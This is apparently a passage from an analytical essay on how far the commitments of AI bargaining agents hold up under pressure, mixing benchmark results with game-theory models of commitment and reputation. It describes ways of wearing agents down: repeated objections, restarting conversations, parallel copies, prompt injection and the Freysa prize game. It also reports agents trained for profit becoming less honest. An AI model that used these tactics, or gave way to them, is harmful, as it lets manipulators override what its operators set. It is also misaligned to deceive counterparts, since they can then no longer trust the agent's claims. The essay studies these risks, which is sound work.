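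But not every model became safer with time. Bogdanov and colleagues found that failures rose again late in the run for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small. A buyer that concluded from a dozen refusals that either model was robust would have been wrong.

Repetition alone can also change an agent's answer. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested this by repeating the same objection to GPT-4o for ten turns after it had made a correct medical decision. The objection added no new information, but GPT-4o changed its answer in 22.7% of cases. The first change typically came around the fourth to sixth round, so the risk did not simply fall after the first attempt.

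Most of those changes were brief, lasting about one round on average. That would be reassuring in a continuing consultation, but less so in a bargain, where the buyer can close the deal while the agent wavers. Pressing for a specific wrong answer changed fewer decisions, but the changes lasted longer.

The simple rule of stopping when the next attempt isn't worthwhile can fail if the chance of success rises later. If the chance only falls or stays constant, a buyer that doesn't gain from the next attempt won't gain from any after it. But if the chance peaks at the fifth round, the buyer may do best to make several attempts that wouldn't be worthwhile on their own. The result comes from GPT-4o, an old model, and concerns diagnoses rather than prices, but it is a reason not to treat three or four refusals as proof that an agent is robust.

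The tests with the most attempts involve third parties who use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, those last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The result for ten attempts is close to that prediction but the result for a hundred is far below it, so anyone who tested the model with only ten would have underestimated how many cases resist for much longer.

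An agent's resistance may depend as much on its situation as on the agent itself. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5, in which attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within fifteen attempts. However, none of these rates can serve as *y* in a negotiation, because a hidden instruction is not an argument for a lower price.

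Some negotiation tests script the opponent to concede steadily. At the baseline setting in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the scripted counterpart gives up 26% of the remaining distance to its limit with each counter-offer, so 41% of the original distance is left after three. An agent tuned against such an opponent would learn that persistence nearly always gains something. It would then keep arguing, without gaining anything, against the holders that never lost in the $100 games.

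### Starting again in a new conversation

A falling success rate can have different causes, and the cause matters if the buyer can open a new conversation. The agents that remain after several refusals may be the ones that are hardest to persuade, or the refusals already in the context may make another refusal more likely. An agent might also hold firm in one conversation and give in during the next because of chance variation in its first reply.

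If the 60% and the 40% are different agents, a new conversation doesn't help, because what the buyer has learned about this seller still applies. But if they are different conversations with the same agent, the buyer should start again after every refusal, because a new conversation has a 5% chance of success and continuing has a 4.6% chance. Restarting each time keeps the chance at 5%, so the buyer never has a reason to stop. The commitment then survives twenty attempts with probability 0.36 instead of 0.63.

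*Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) describes a test in which one copy of DeepSeek-Chat tried to persuade another to accept false claims. Each attempt was a new conversation, so the target had no memory of having refused. The simplest method succeeded within eight attempts in 96% of fifty cases. The researchers attribute this partly to the loss of "refusal inertia", a model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier refusals it can see.

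The 96% alone does not establish that explanation. A model with a one-in-three chance of giving way on each attempt would produce the same figure over eight independent attempts. The same model also acted as persuader, target and judge, and the target loses nothing by agreeing to a false fact. Still, the result fits the $100 games, where the same pair could reach very different outcomes. A buyer that restarts relies on that variation.

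One side can also remember more than the other. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which an agent buys from the same suppliers repeatedly over a simulated year. Each supplier has a private minimum price that persists, but every negotiation session starts afresh. The supplier never sells below its minimum, so the minimum can be no higher than the lowest price the buyer has already won. A buyer that keeps records can therefore push the price down towards the minimum over many sessions. Each session has a cost, so the benchmark also tests whether the buyer knows when another one isn't worth opening.

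If a firm runs many copies of its selling agent, a buyer can open twenty conversations at once, rather than starting over after each refusal, and keep the best offer. If each copy has an independent 5% chance of giving way, at least one of the twenty will do so 64% of the time. If the copies share a disposition never to yield, trying twenty is no better than trying one. But if they share a weakness, an argument that works on one will probably work on others, so a frequent buyer could gain much more than 0.3 from finding it.

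One agent's failure might also spread to others that see it. Bogdanov and colleagues let some of their agents see what others had chosen. This didn't measurably change how often they failed, but it did change the reasons they gave. These agents cited what others had done in 5% of their failures.

### What stops the pressing

In the limiting case, the buyer can keep arguing without losing anything, and every seller can eventually yield. If either condition fails, the seller regains some leverage.

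The simplest change is to limit how many times the buyer can try to persuade the seller. If the buyer has only five attempts, a seller with a 5% chance of yielding to each one holds firm with probability 0.77. A demand of 0.8 then earns the seller 0.73 on average, even if each attempt is free. The limit must apply to the buyer rather than to each conversation, because otherwise the buyer can open another one. The seller's side therefore needs some memory across sessions and a way to recognise who is asking.

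Charging for each attempt also works, and one example is a public game played with real money. In November 2024, the makers of an agent called Freysa invited anyone to pay to message it and try to obtain a prize it had been instructed never to release. According to Bitcoinist, a message cost around $10 at first, and 70% of each fee went into the prize. Willison records in *0xfreysa/agent* that 195 people had sent 482 messages by the time one succeeded. By then a message cost $444.36 and the prize was worth around $45,000, so a message was worth sending only if its chance of success was above about 1%.

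At a success rate of one in 482, the last message would have been a bad bet. Its sender may have had good reason to think it was better than the earlier ones, or may just have been lucky. The stopping rule is based on every attempt having the same chance of success, but a buyer's new argument may have a better chance than the record of old ones suggests.

A deadline limits the number of attempts a buyer can make, and delay reduces the value of a deal after each failed one. Suppose the only loss from a failed attempt is a 1% drop in the value of a later deal. A seller that yields to 5% of attempts can then demand 0.58 before the buyer has reason to press it. If each failure destroys 5% of the value, the seller can demand 0.74. However, agents can exchange messages in seconds, so the loss per attempt may be tiny unless the seller's software makes the buyer wait.

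*'Take it or Leave it' Offers* analyses negotiators who can threaten to leave unless the other side accepts their demand, and finds that the option of setting a deadline shifts bargaining power towards whoever can influence the deadline. If the deadline exists only in the agent's context, the buyer can try to argue the agent out of it, which wouldn't work if software closed the negotiation at noon.

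Some sellers may never yield. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006) describes a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in which each player has a small probability of being committed to holding out for a certain share. The bargaining then resembles a war of attrition, where each side waits for the other to give in. Flexible players have a reason to imitate committed ones, because the other side might mistake their refusals for real commitment.

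Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model by introducing obstinate types into bargaining experiments, and participants imitated them. Because a flexible player may refuse in order to look obstinate, a refusal is weaker evidence of robustness than the update above assumes.

A language-model agent that yields at random is not imitating anyone, but its operator could train it to refuse the first few requests. In the mixed population, this would be enough to stop the buyer from arguing. The buyer expected to gain only 0.013 by arguing, so if it knew that its first two attempts would fail and cost it 0.02, it would do better to accept 0.2 immediately. The yielding sellers would then also get 0.8, even though they would be no harder to persuade after the second message.

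Training may also produce agents that hardly ever yield. The small model that Sadab and colleagues trained on refusals kept all its money through all ten requests in 98% of games. It faced only two requesters, both small models, so a persistent human or a stronger agent might still find an argument that works. If each attempt has even a slight chance of succeeding and the counterpart can keep trying without penalty or limit, the commitment will eventually fail.

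## How a counterpart can estimate whether a commitment will hold

A counterpart usually has to decide how far to rely on a commitment before anyone has tested it under pressure, so it needs an estimate of *h* and some idea of how wrong that estimate could be. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers who study automated systems treat trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes that trust. A buyer that believes every seller keeps its commitments 90% of the time will be right about some sellers, but its trust isn't calibrated, because it would believe the same of a seller that always gave in.

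### The model's name and its record

The easiest thing to find out about an agent is often which model it runs on, and in the $100 games the holder's identity mattered far more than the requester's. But the model's name isn't enough to estimate *h*. A company could truthfully say that its agent runs on Qwen3-8B even after the persuasion training that made that model give away most of its money. The agent's skill at persuading others doesn't seem to help either. Sadab and colleagues found almost no correlation between how often an agent won as a requester and as a holder, although fifteen agents are too few to rule out a moderate one.

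A record of similar deals is better evidence, and it is more useful for judging an AI agent than a person. Two salespeople at the same firm may differ greatly in how firmly they hold a price, whereas copies of an agent have the same weights. If the copies' instructions and tools also match, a thousand deals by fifty copies are as informative as a thousand deals by the copy the buyer faces. However, once people learn of an argument that works on one copy, the earlier record will overstate *h* for all of them.

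Hidden instructions can make two copies of an agent behave differently. In a negotiation transcript in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent's user had privately authorised it to pay $43 if the other side would not take $42. The other side refused $42, and the agent paid $43. A copy without that instruction might have kept arguing, and the other side could not tell which kind of copy it faced.

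Whether a commitment will hold also depends on the agent's tools and memory. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent could never have kept because of how its operator deployed it. For instance, an agent that remembers nothing between conversations might promise to follow up next week. Its *h* is close to zero however well it resists persuasion, while a copy with a calendar might keep the same promise nearly every time.

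An update can also make a track record out of date. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 324 situations in which a model must decide how far to rely on an imperfect partner. In one, a software change after the first job alters the partner's performance on one type of work but not on another. The first result becomes weaker evidence about later work of the affected type, and results from the other type provide no evidence about that work. A real counterpart may not know that an update has happened.

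Records from a different kind of deal deserve much less weight. In the six games that Shi and colleagues repeated over ten rounds, a model's average rate of breaking its announcements in five games predicted its rate in the sixth with an error of about 30 percentage points. The average of all the other results, regardless of model, predicted it just as well, so a model's own record in other games added nothing in this data, though this is a rough check on only eighteen results.

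Even a record from the same game can mislead if it comes from a different part of the game. When Claude Opus 4.6 agents shared a restaurant bill, they broke all their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in each round after that. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 agents broke 10% of their announcements in the first round and about a third from the fourth round on.

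### What the agent or its operator discloses

An operator could show the counterpart the agent's instructions. This would help rule out a secret order to concede, if the agent really runs on them. *h* would still be very uncertain, because the holders in the $100 games behaved very differently under identical instructions. A disclosed block in program code is stronger evidence, but only if the counterpart can check that the code is running and who can change it.

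Claims an agent makes during the bargain are weaker evidence. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of agents bargain over groceries. In some trials, one agent knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. A judge model rated the informed agents' honesty about their own limits at an average of 1.0 to 1.3, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents scored 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, slightly above the neutral 2.

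The uninformed agents' credulity did not seem to hurt them much, because they still got more than half of the surplus. But when the researchers trained agents to earn more from bargaining, the agents became less honest as well as better at bargaining. A seller's statement that it cannot go below 0.8 is therefore poor evidence of *h*, particularly if its operator has trained it to earn more.

### What a clean test can establish

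A counterpart may be able to test the agent before the deal, or run its own copy if the weights are public. Suppose the agent never fails in 60 independent trials. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.9%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound.

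The number of tests a counterpart needs depends on its threshold. The customer whose threshold is *h* = 0.6 needs only six clean trials to support that figure at the same level of confidence. The next table gives the lowest *h* that a clean run supports, first for one persuasion attempt like the one tested and then for twenty independent attempts.

| Clean trials | Lowest *h* for one attempt | Lowest *h* for twenty attempts |
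|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Sixty trials without a failure, each using one message, are therefore compatible with a commitment that fails 63% of the time against twenty messages. This calculation assumes that the real messages resemble those in the test. The trials put no bound on the failure rate under stronger or better-aimed pressure, such as an argument written by an opponent that has studied the agent, however many weaker arguments the agent has resisted.

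The trials must also be independent. If the tester uses ten situations six times each, and the agent always responds to a given situation the same way, the tester has only ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 26%. Who reports the results also matters. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing sixty trials in a row, so a supplier that runs fifteen such batches has about an even chance of getting at least one clean batch to show its customers.

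When the test differs from the deal, the counterpart should move its estimate towards the average for comparable agents, because part of any extreme result comes from the particular test and won't carry over to the deal. Suppose comparable agents keep their commitments 70% of the time, and the counterpart gives that average the weight of ten trials. If the agent keeps its commitment in all sixty trials of the same deal, the estimate is (7 + 60)/(10 + 60), or 0.96. If the test is so different that six trials count as only one, the estimate is (7 + 10)/(10 + 10), or 0.85.

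A short test may be enough to compare agents. Sadab and colleagues took twenty random games for each holder and compared how often it refused the first request with its losses in its other games. The rank correlation between refusals and losses was −0.74. With five games it was −0.65, and forty games were no better than twenty. But the first requests came from the tournament, and the researchers did not test using the same request every time, as a company probably would.

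The agent's first reply in the deal itself is also evidence. In the $100 games, the chance that a holder would never give anything was 47% overall, but about 76% if the holder gave nothing in the first reply. That still leaves roughly a one-in-four chance of a later concession.

More testing isn't always worthwhile. Suppose a customer can pay 60 for a promise worth 100 if kept, and thinks *h*, the probability that the agent keeps it, is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.4. Buying would gain the customer 5 on average. If it knew *h*, it would buy only at 0.9 and gain 15 on average, so the information is worth up to 10. If the two possible values were 0.9 and 0.7, it would buy either way, and the information would be worth nothing.

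Six of the seven language models that Chu and Huang evaluated bought many tests they did not need. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where skipping it was best. Of the 108 unneeded tests the models bought, 61 could not have reduced later costs even if they had been free. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, choosing the best action at all three stages in 97% of the benchmark's main scenarios.

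### Reputation and imitation

A seller that knows buyers will study its record has a reason to manage that record. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) examine this using a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than sharing the market. If everyone is certain of that, the store will not fight the last competitor, so fighting the one before it cannot deter anybody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor. Both papers show that if there is even a small chance that the store is a type that always fights, an ordinary store can profit from fighting early competitors to look like that type.

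The same logic applies to the demand for 0.8. Suppose the seller makes it to one buyer after another, a refused offer lapses, and each buyer sees what happened before. The seller may be unyielding, or flexible and willing to give way whenever that benefits it. A buyer accepts 0.2 only if it thinks the seller is at least 60% likely to hold. The last buyer knows that a flexible seller has no later deals to protect and will settle for half, so it accepts only if it is at least 60% sure that the seller is unyielding.

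With three buyers left, a flexible seller has a reason to hold firm. Holding firm against the first buyer costs it 0.5, but it gains an extra 0.3 from each of the other two if they are convinced. Suppose the first buyer thinks there is a 36% chance that the seller is unyielding, and a flexible seller holds firm just often enough to make the overall chance of holding firm 60%. If the seller then holds firm, the probability that it is unyielding rises to 0.36/0.6, or 60%, which is enough to convince the later buyers. Because of the 60% chance that the seller will hold firm, the first buyer accepts 0.2, even though the seller is probably flexible.

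| Buyers left, including this one | Lowest chance of an unyielding seller at which the buyer accepts 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 60% |
| 3 or 4 | 36% |
| 5 or 6 | 22% |
| 9 or 10 | 8% |
| 19 or 20 | 0.6% |

If twenty buyers initially see an 8% chance that the seller is unyielding, a flexible seller gets a 0.8 share from each of the first twelve without refusing anyone. The thirteenth presses for a better deal because too few deals remain to make the seller likely to hold firm. From then on, a flexible seller expects no more than the even split it would have got anyway.

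A persuadable language-model agent can also profit by imitating an unyielding seller while nobody presses it, but it may be unable to keep up the imitation once somebody does. Unlike the flexible seller in the model, an agent worn down by persuasion doesn't choose when to give way. One visible concession proves that it isn't unyielding, and if buyers can recognise its copies, a concession by any of them shows that they can all give way. An operator can delay this by having software refuse on the agent's behalf.

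Imitating an unyielding seller also fails if buyers can test the agent privately. A buyer with its own copy of the weights can find out how the model responds to pressure without waiting for a public concession. If the offer stays open and buyers lose nothing by pressing, every buyer who isn't certain that the seller is unyielding will press, whatever the seller's reputation.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models a war of attrition in which both sides of a single bargain have such doubts. Suppose the seller insists on 0.8 of the surplus and the buyer on 0.5, each has a 5% chance of being obstinate, and delay shrinks both sides' payoffs at the same rate. The seller loses more by waiting, since it could have 0.5 at once while the buyer could have only 0.2, so it will wait only if the buyer seems likely to give in soon. A buyer that holds out therefore comes to look obstinate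 2.5 times as fast as the seller does. This makes a greedy demand harder to pass off as obstinacy than a modest one, and in the equilibrium with these numbers, the seller gives in immediately about 83% of the time.

### Whether trust in agents matches their performance

Some models adjust their trust to a partner's record quite well. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how often an agent would pay to check a teammate's work. Four agents had to combine their answers to escape from a room, and a wrong final password killed the agent that submitted it. Three agents ran on the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script. When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models tested made 60% to 85% fewer checks than the same models without memory of earlier games. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 checks a game to 5.7.

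The spacing of failures also affected where the models aimed their checks. After the scripted agent failed in two games in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that agent's puzzle. When the two failures were far apart, it aimed only 24% there, about the same as with no history. Spacing should make little difference if the chance of failure never changes. A cluster could be a sign of a change, such as an update, but Chen notes that the latest failure was more recent when the failures were spread out.

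After a single failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly checked the agent that had failed, while the two larger Claude models checked the whole team. Checking everyone makes more sense if the teammates are copies of the failed agent than if they have nothing in common with it.

An agent may also report little trust in its partners and still rely on them. In the ten-round games, Shi and colleagues found that agents' ratings of one another's trustworthiness generally moved in the right direction within groups running on one model, but were not always well calibrated. The Llama-4-Maverick agent that earned so little when it shared a bill with four GPT-5.2 agents rated them only 1.2 to 1.8 out of 5 on average, yet it apparently kept acting on their announcements. A counterpart that knows an agent's ratings therefore still needs to observe what the agent does.

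People do not always adjust either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the persuader's success rate stayed the same from trial to trial. The rate was also as high as in the helpful condition of an earlier experiment, but that comparison is weak because the two experiments ran at different times. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a small simulation of a romance scam in which a language model posing as a person earned more trust than a human operator with the same instructions. The model recovered easily even after forgetting a participant's name.

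Trusting too little is also a danger. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that people in earlier experiments sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes discounted information too heavily. Most of this evidence concerns answers, announcements or a partner's competence. None of these experiments measured whether people or models correctly predict how often an agent will keep a promise that others are trying to undo.

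### From evidence to a decision

The customer who pays 60 in advance for something worth 100, with no refund, needs an *h* of at least 0.6. Suppose it expects six rivals to try to get the agent to cancel its promise. The figures below are invented, but real ones would be used in the same way.

1. **Choose the reference class.** The customer looks for agents with the same model, similar instructions and tools, and similar promises to keep. Suppose these agents keep 70% of their promises when three people try to cancel them. The customer gives this average the weight of ten trials.

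2. **Estimate *h* under the pressure expected.** The customer runs twenty trials with three people trying to cancel, and the agent keeps its promise in eighteen. The trials are simpler than the real deal, so each counts as half, and the estimate is (7 + 9)/(10 + 10), or 0.8. If the rivals' attempts are independent, six rivals reduce it to about 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

3. **Allow for change.** Suppose there is a 20% chance that the supplier has changed the model or its instructions since the trials. The customer would then have only the reference class to go on, which gives about 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.49, or 0.61, with a 90% range from about 0.33 to 0.85.

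4. **Compare the estimate with the threshold.** At 0.61, the customer gains about 1 on average by paying. An agent that passed 90% of its trials is only just worth relying on.

With three rivals instead of six, the estimate would be 0.78 and the average gain 18. The pressure the customer expects therefore matters more here than the chance of an update. A buyer facing a committed demand can follow the same steps, except that it controls much of the pressure itself.

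If the customer cares only about its average gain, it can ignore the width of the range when deciding whether to pay for this one promise. But the width does affect whether more tests are worth buying, and they may well be when the range extends so far on both sides of 0.6. It also affects how many such promises the customer should rely on at once. If ten promises come from copies of the same agent and the estimate is wrong for one, it is probably wrong for all ten, so the customer shouldn't treat them as separate risks.

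Even a correct estimate doesn't guarantee a good decision. Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities of their partners' states in 24 scenarios, which corrected some mistakes but caused new ones. GPT-6 Luna, for example, fixed four of its six wrong decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right. An operator that relies on an agent to judge other agents' commitments may therefore do better to have ordinary software compare the estimate with the threshold.

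## What happens when both sides' commitments may give way

Both sides may have made demands that could give way. Suppose the seller and the buyer each demand 0.6 of the surplus before hearing from the other, and each demand holds independently with probability *h*. If only one demand holds, the side that made it gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. If both demands give way, the two sides split the surplus evenly. If both hold, neither side gets anything.

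The chance of an impasse is *h*², which is 0.64 when *h* is 0.8 and 0.25 when *h* is 0.5. Each side averages (1 − *h*²)/2. The last column of the table shows what a side would average if it made no demand and took 0.4 whenever the other side held firm.

| *h* | Chance of impasse if both demand 0.6 | Average for each side if both demand 0.6 | Average for a side with no demand, facing a demand for 0.6 |
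|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.495 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.40 |

When *h* is below 0.2, a side does better by demanding 0.6 even if it knows the other side will do the same. At an *h* of 0.1, the demand gains it 0.1 in the 9% of cases where only its own commitment holds, and loses it 0.4 in the 1% of cases where both hold. Both sides therefore make the demand and run a small risk of impasse, although each would get 0.5 if neither did. When *h* is above 0.2, the risk of impasse if both commit is large enough that a side expecting a demand for 0.6 does better to stay flexible.

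These figures assume that the two commitments fail independently. If both agents run on the same model, their commitments might hold or fail together. If they always did, the chance of an impasse would be *h*, or 80% instead of 64% when *h* is 0.8.

### Crawford's model of disagreement

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, gave Schelling's account of commitment its first formal model. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, rebuilds it with a slightly simpler rule for compromise:

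1. The two sides announce demands at the same moment. If the demands add up to no more than 1, each side gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over.
2. If the demands add up to more than 1, each side learns what backing down would cost it, but not what it would cost the other. The cost is either zero or more than the whole surplus, and both sides know the probability *q* that it is high.
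3. Each side then chooses, again at the same moment, whether to stick to its demand or concede. If one concedes, it gets what the other's demand leaves. If both concede, they meet halfway between the two demands. If both stick, there is an impasse.

A side with a high cost never concedes, so *q* corresponds to *h* in the example. Unlike in the example, a side with no cost still has a choice, and it might stick in the hope that the other side will concede.

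Crawford found that when *q* is low enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. In Dutta's version, this happens whenever *q* is below one half. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and both sides plan to ask for half. If the seller asks for 0.6 instead, it gets 0.6 in the 16% of cases where its cost is high and the buyer's is zero. In the 80% of cases where the seller's cost is zero, it can concede and still get at least 0.5. It gets nothing only in the 4% of cases where both costs are high. Its average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.528, so an agreement to ask for half would not last. If *q* were 0.6, both costs would be high 36% of the time, and the same demand would reduce the seller's average to 0.352.

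In an earlier draft, Dutta constructs an equilibrium in which each side demands (1 + *q*)/2. When *q* is 0.2, each side demands 0.6 and the chance of an impasse is 4%. With these demands, a side with no cost of backing down does equally well by sticking or conceding. Sticking gets it 0.6 four times in five and nothing otherwise, while conceding gets it 0.5 four times in five and 0.4 otherwise, so it averages 0.48 either way. If the other side demanded any more, this side would stick.

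When *q* is high, both sides can safely ask for half, but agreement is not guaranteed because the equilibrium with incompatible demands still exists. In that equilibrium, at a *q* of 0.8, each side would demand 0.9, and they would lose the surplus 64% of the time. Neither would gain by lowering its demand alone, because a compatible demand would get it only 0.1, while demanding 0.9 would get it 0.18 on average.

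### Why the commitment fails

Later models differ mainly in what they assume about failure, and the risk of impasse depends heavily on that assumption.

In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), both sides know in advance the penalty for backing down, which grows with the size of the concession. In the only equilibrium, no surplus is lost, and a side gets a larger share the more its penalty rises with each additional bit of concession.

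Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, gets a similar result when the two sides have only one chance to concede. If each side loses 1 for every unit it falls short of its demand, the seller's equilibrium share can be anything from one third to two thirds. If the seller's penalty doubles, the range rises to between one half and three quarters. The sides avoid an impasse because, before making their demands, they can work out who would concede.

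An impasse therefore arises when the parties make demands without knowing whether their commitments will hold, not merely because commitments can fail. Miettinen (2022) reviews the past two decades of work in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* and concludes that the key finding is that costly commitments with uncertain success may make inefficiency unavoidable.

It might help if the uncertainty ended before either side had to concede. Dutta (2011) studies this case and uses an Indian anti-corruption campaign as one example. The campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about a bill, and neither could be sure how the public would react. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare had far more support to lose by retreating, and the government eventually backed down.

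However, making costs public does not remove the risk of impasse if they can only be zero or prohibitive. If costs can also take any value in between, and each side observes them with a very small error, impasse disappears when both sides face the same cost. It also disappears when the costs are independent and tend to be at least as high as costs spread evenly across the range.

A seller that asks for more strengthens the buyer's commitment, making the buyer less likely to give way. A buyer left with 0.4 will concede if backing down costs it less than 0.4, but a buyer left with 0.1 will concede only if the cost is below 0.1. If the cost is always either zero or prohibitive, the size of the demand doesn't have this effect.

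A 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen removes the choice of whether to concede. As Dutta describes it, each commitment either binds or fails with a fixed probability, and a side whose commitment fails has to back down. Both sides then demand the entire surplus. When one side demands everything, the other gets nothing if that commitment binds, whatever it demanded itself, so it may as well demand everything too in case the commitment fails.

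In the 2008 model, a side also pays a small fee to attempt a commitment. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) say in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* that this fee can make an impasse considerably more likely. The fee especially discourages modest demands. A side with no commitment already gets whatever the other's demand leaves, so it has no reason to pay to commit to the same amount.

In the earlier draft, Dutta objects that it is unclear why a party would ever have to back down regardless of what the other side does. If the other side is about to concede, a party that faces no penalty would rather hold its position. This is a fair objection to a model of rational negotiators, but an agent whose commitment has eroded may not make that calculation. A buyer can talk a seller's agent into accepting less just as the buyer was about to give in. A fixed chance that a commitment fails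 may therefore describe persuadable agents better than it describes people. If so, the more pessimistic predictions apply to these agents, because the restraint in Dutta's model comes from agents weighing what they would lose by conceding.

Miettinen and Vanberg also give commitments a fixed chance of failure, in a model where three or more parties make new commitments each round. In their example, a country bases its position in climate talks on its emissions per person. If new data show those emissions are higher than expected, the country has an excuse to concede. This resembles erosion by argument, because the commitment fails once its justification no longer holds.

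If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium in which each party makes the most aggressive commitment it can and hopes that all the others fail. They then reach a deal only if at most one commitment holds. If each commitment holds 20% of the time, this happens in 90% of rounds with three parties but only 38% with ten. If commitments rarely bind, every equilibrium in which strategies stay the same from round to round involves some loss. When all the parties make modest demands, at least one gains by asking for the share that becomes available if someone else's commitment fails.

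If a deal needs the consent of all but one party, or of any smaller majority, the loss disappears. Whoever proposes a deal can leave out the party that demands the most, so the parties compete to ask for less. An operator that sends an agent to negotiate with many others should therefore consider the voting rule as well as how firm the agents are.

### When commitments almost never hold

In May 2015, the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras told the public that his government could not possibly back down on pensions and labour law in its talks with creditors. Two months later, he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of his "red lines". In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why anyone would make such announcements when most observers expect them to fail, and shows that even very weak commitments can determine how bargainers divide a surplus.

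In the basic model, the seller and the buyer each propose a price and can try to commit to it. Each attempt binds with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, that side can insist on its price or compromise, and if both compromise they meet in the middle. As *ε* falls to zero, the outcome of every equilibrium in which neither side randomises (a pure-strategy equilibrium) approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. This is an even split if both sides value a share in proportion to its size. If the buyer is risk-averse and instead values its share by its square root, the seller gets two thirds.

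Suppose both sides proposed the same price and each commitment had a probability *ε* = 0.01 of binding. The seller could ask for slightly more, and a buyer whose own commitment had given way would still compromise rather than risk an impasse with a seller whose commitment binds. The seller's gain is roughly proportional to *ε*, but both commitments bind with probability *ε*², or once in 10,000 negotiations. The two sides therefore always make slightly incompatible demands. Each raises its demand until the other would be as willing to insist as to compromise, and how far it can go depends on how much the other would lose in an impasse. These limits balance at the Nash solution. When that solution is an even split, each side demands (1 + *q*)/2, or 0.505, as in Dutta's equilibrium.

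The ratio of the two probabilities matters even when both are tiny. If the two sides are equally good at haggling and the seller is three times as likely as the buyer to be bound, the seller's share approaches three quarters. The limit is the same whether the probabilities start at 3% and 1% or at 0.3% and 0.1%.

Commitments that nearly always fail can have such a large effect because they select one division from many possible equilibria. If *ε* were exactly zero, any division could be an equilibrium in Tatur's model, because after a clash the two sides might expect either one to give way. Weak commitments have much less influence when something else already determines the division. In Crawford's original model, the two sides receive a fixed compromise if neither commits or both back down. Tatur points out that as commitment weakens there, the division approaches that compromise. If two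 agents would split evenly anyway, commitments that hold 1% of the time would hardly change the division.

The division changes with the model's assumptions. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) assumes that conceding always has a known cost that rises with the concession, and that the two sides make new demands after each failure. If the sides never settle on a plan they would both want to renegotiate, the result as these costs become very high is Ehud Kalai's proportional solution, which divides the gains in a fixed ratio. Here the ratio depends on each side's patience and cost of conceding. Dutta also finds equilibria with delay, in which both sides open with extreme demands and soften them over time.

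### Whether it is better that commitments can give way

An erodible commitment offers a way out of a clash. If both sides have already demanded 0.6, reducing *h* from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the average total they share from 0.36 to 0.75. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) finds a similar benefit when commitments last until they decay at random. The two sides commit to incompatible offers and agree once one commitment decays, and faster decay leads to more equal terms. The first decay takes about five rounds on average if each commitment has a 10% chance of decaying in any round, and about fifty if the chance is 1%.

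Erosion also weakens extortion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks describes a lack of credible commitment as an obstacle to cooperation, but also warns that credible commitments can support threats. Suppose an extortionist threatens to cause a loss of 100, and *h* is the probability that the commitment to carry out the threat holds. A victim who cares only about the average result will pay at most 100 × *h*. If the threat costs 30 to prepare, the extortionist loses money by making it when *h* is below 0.3.

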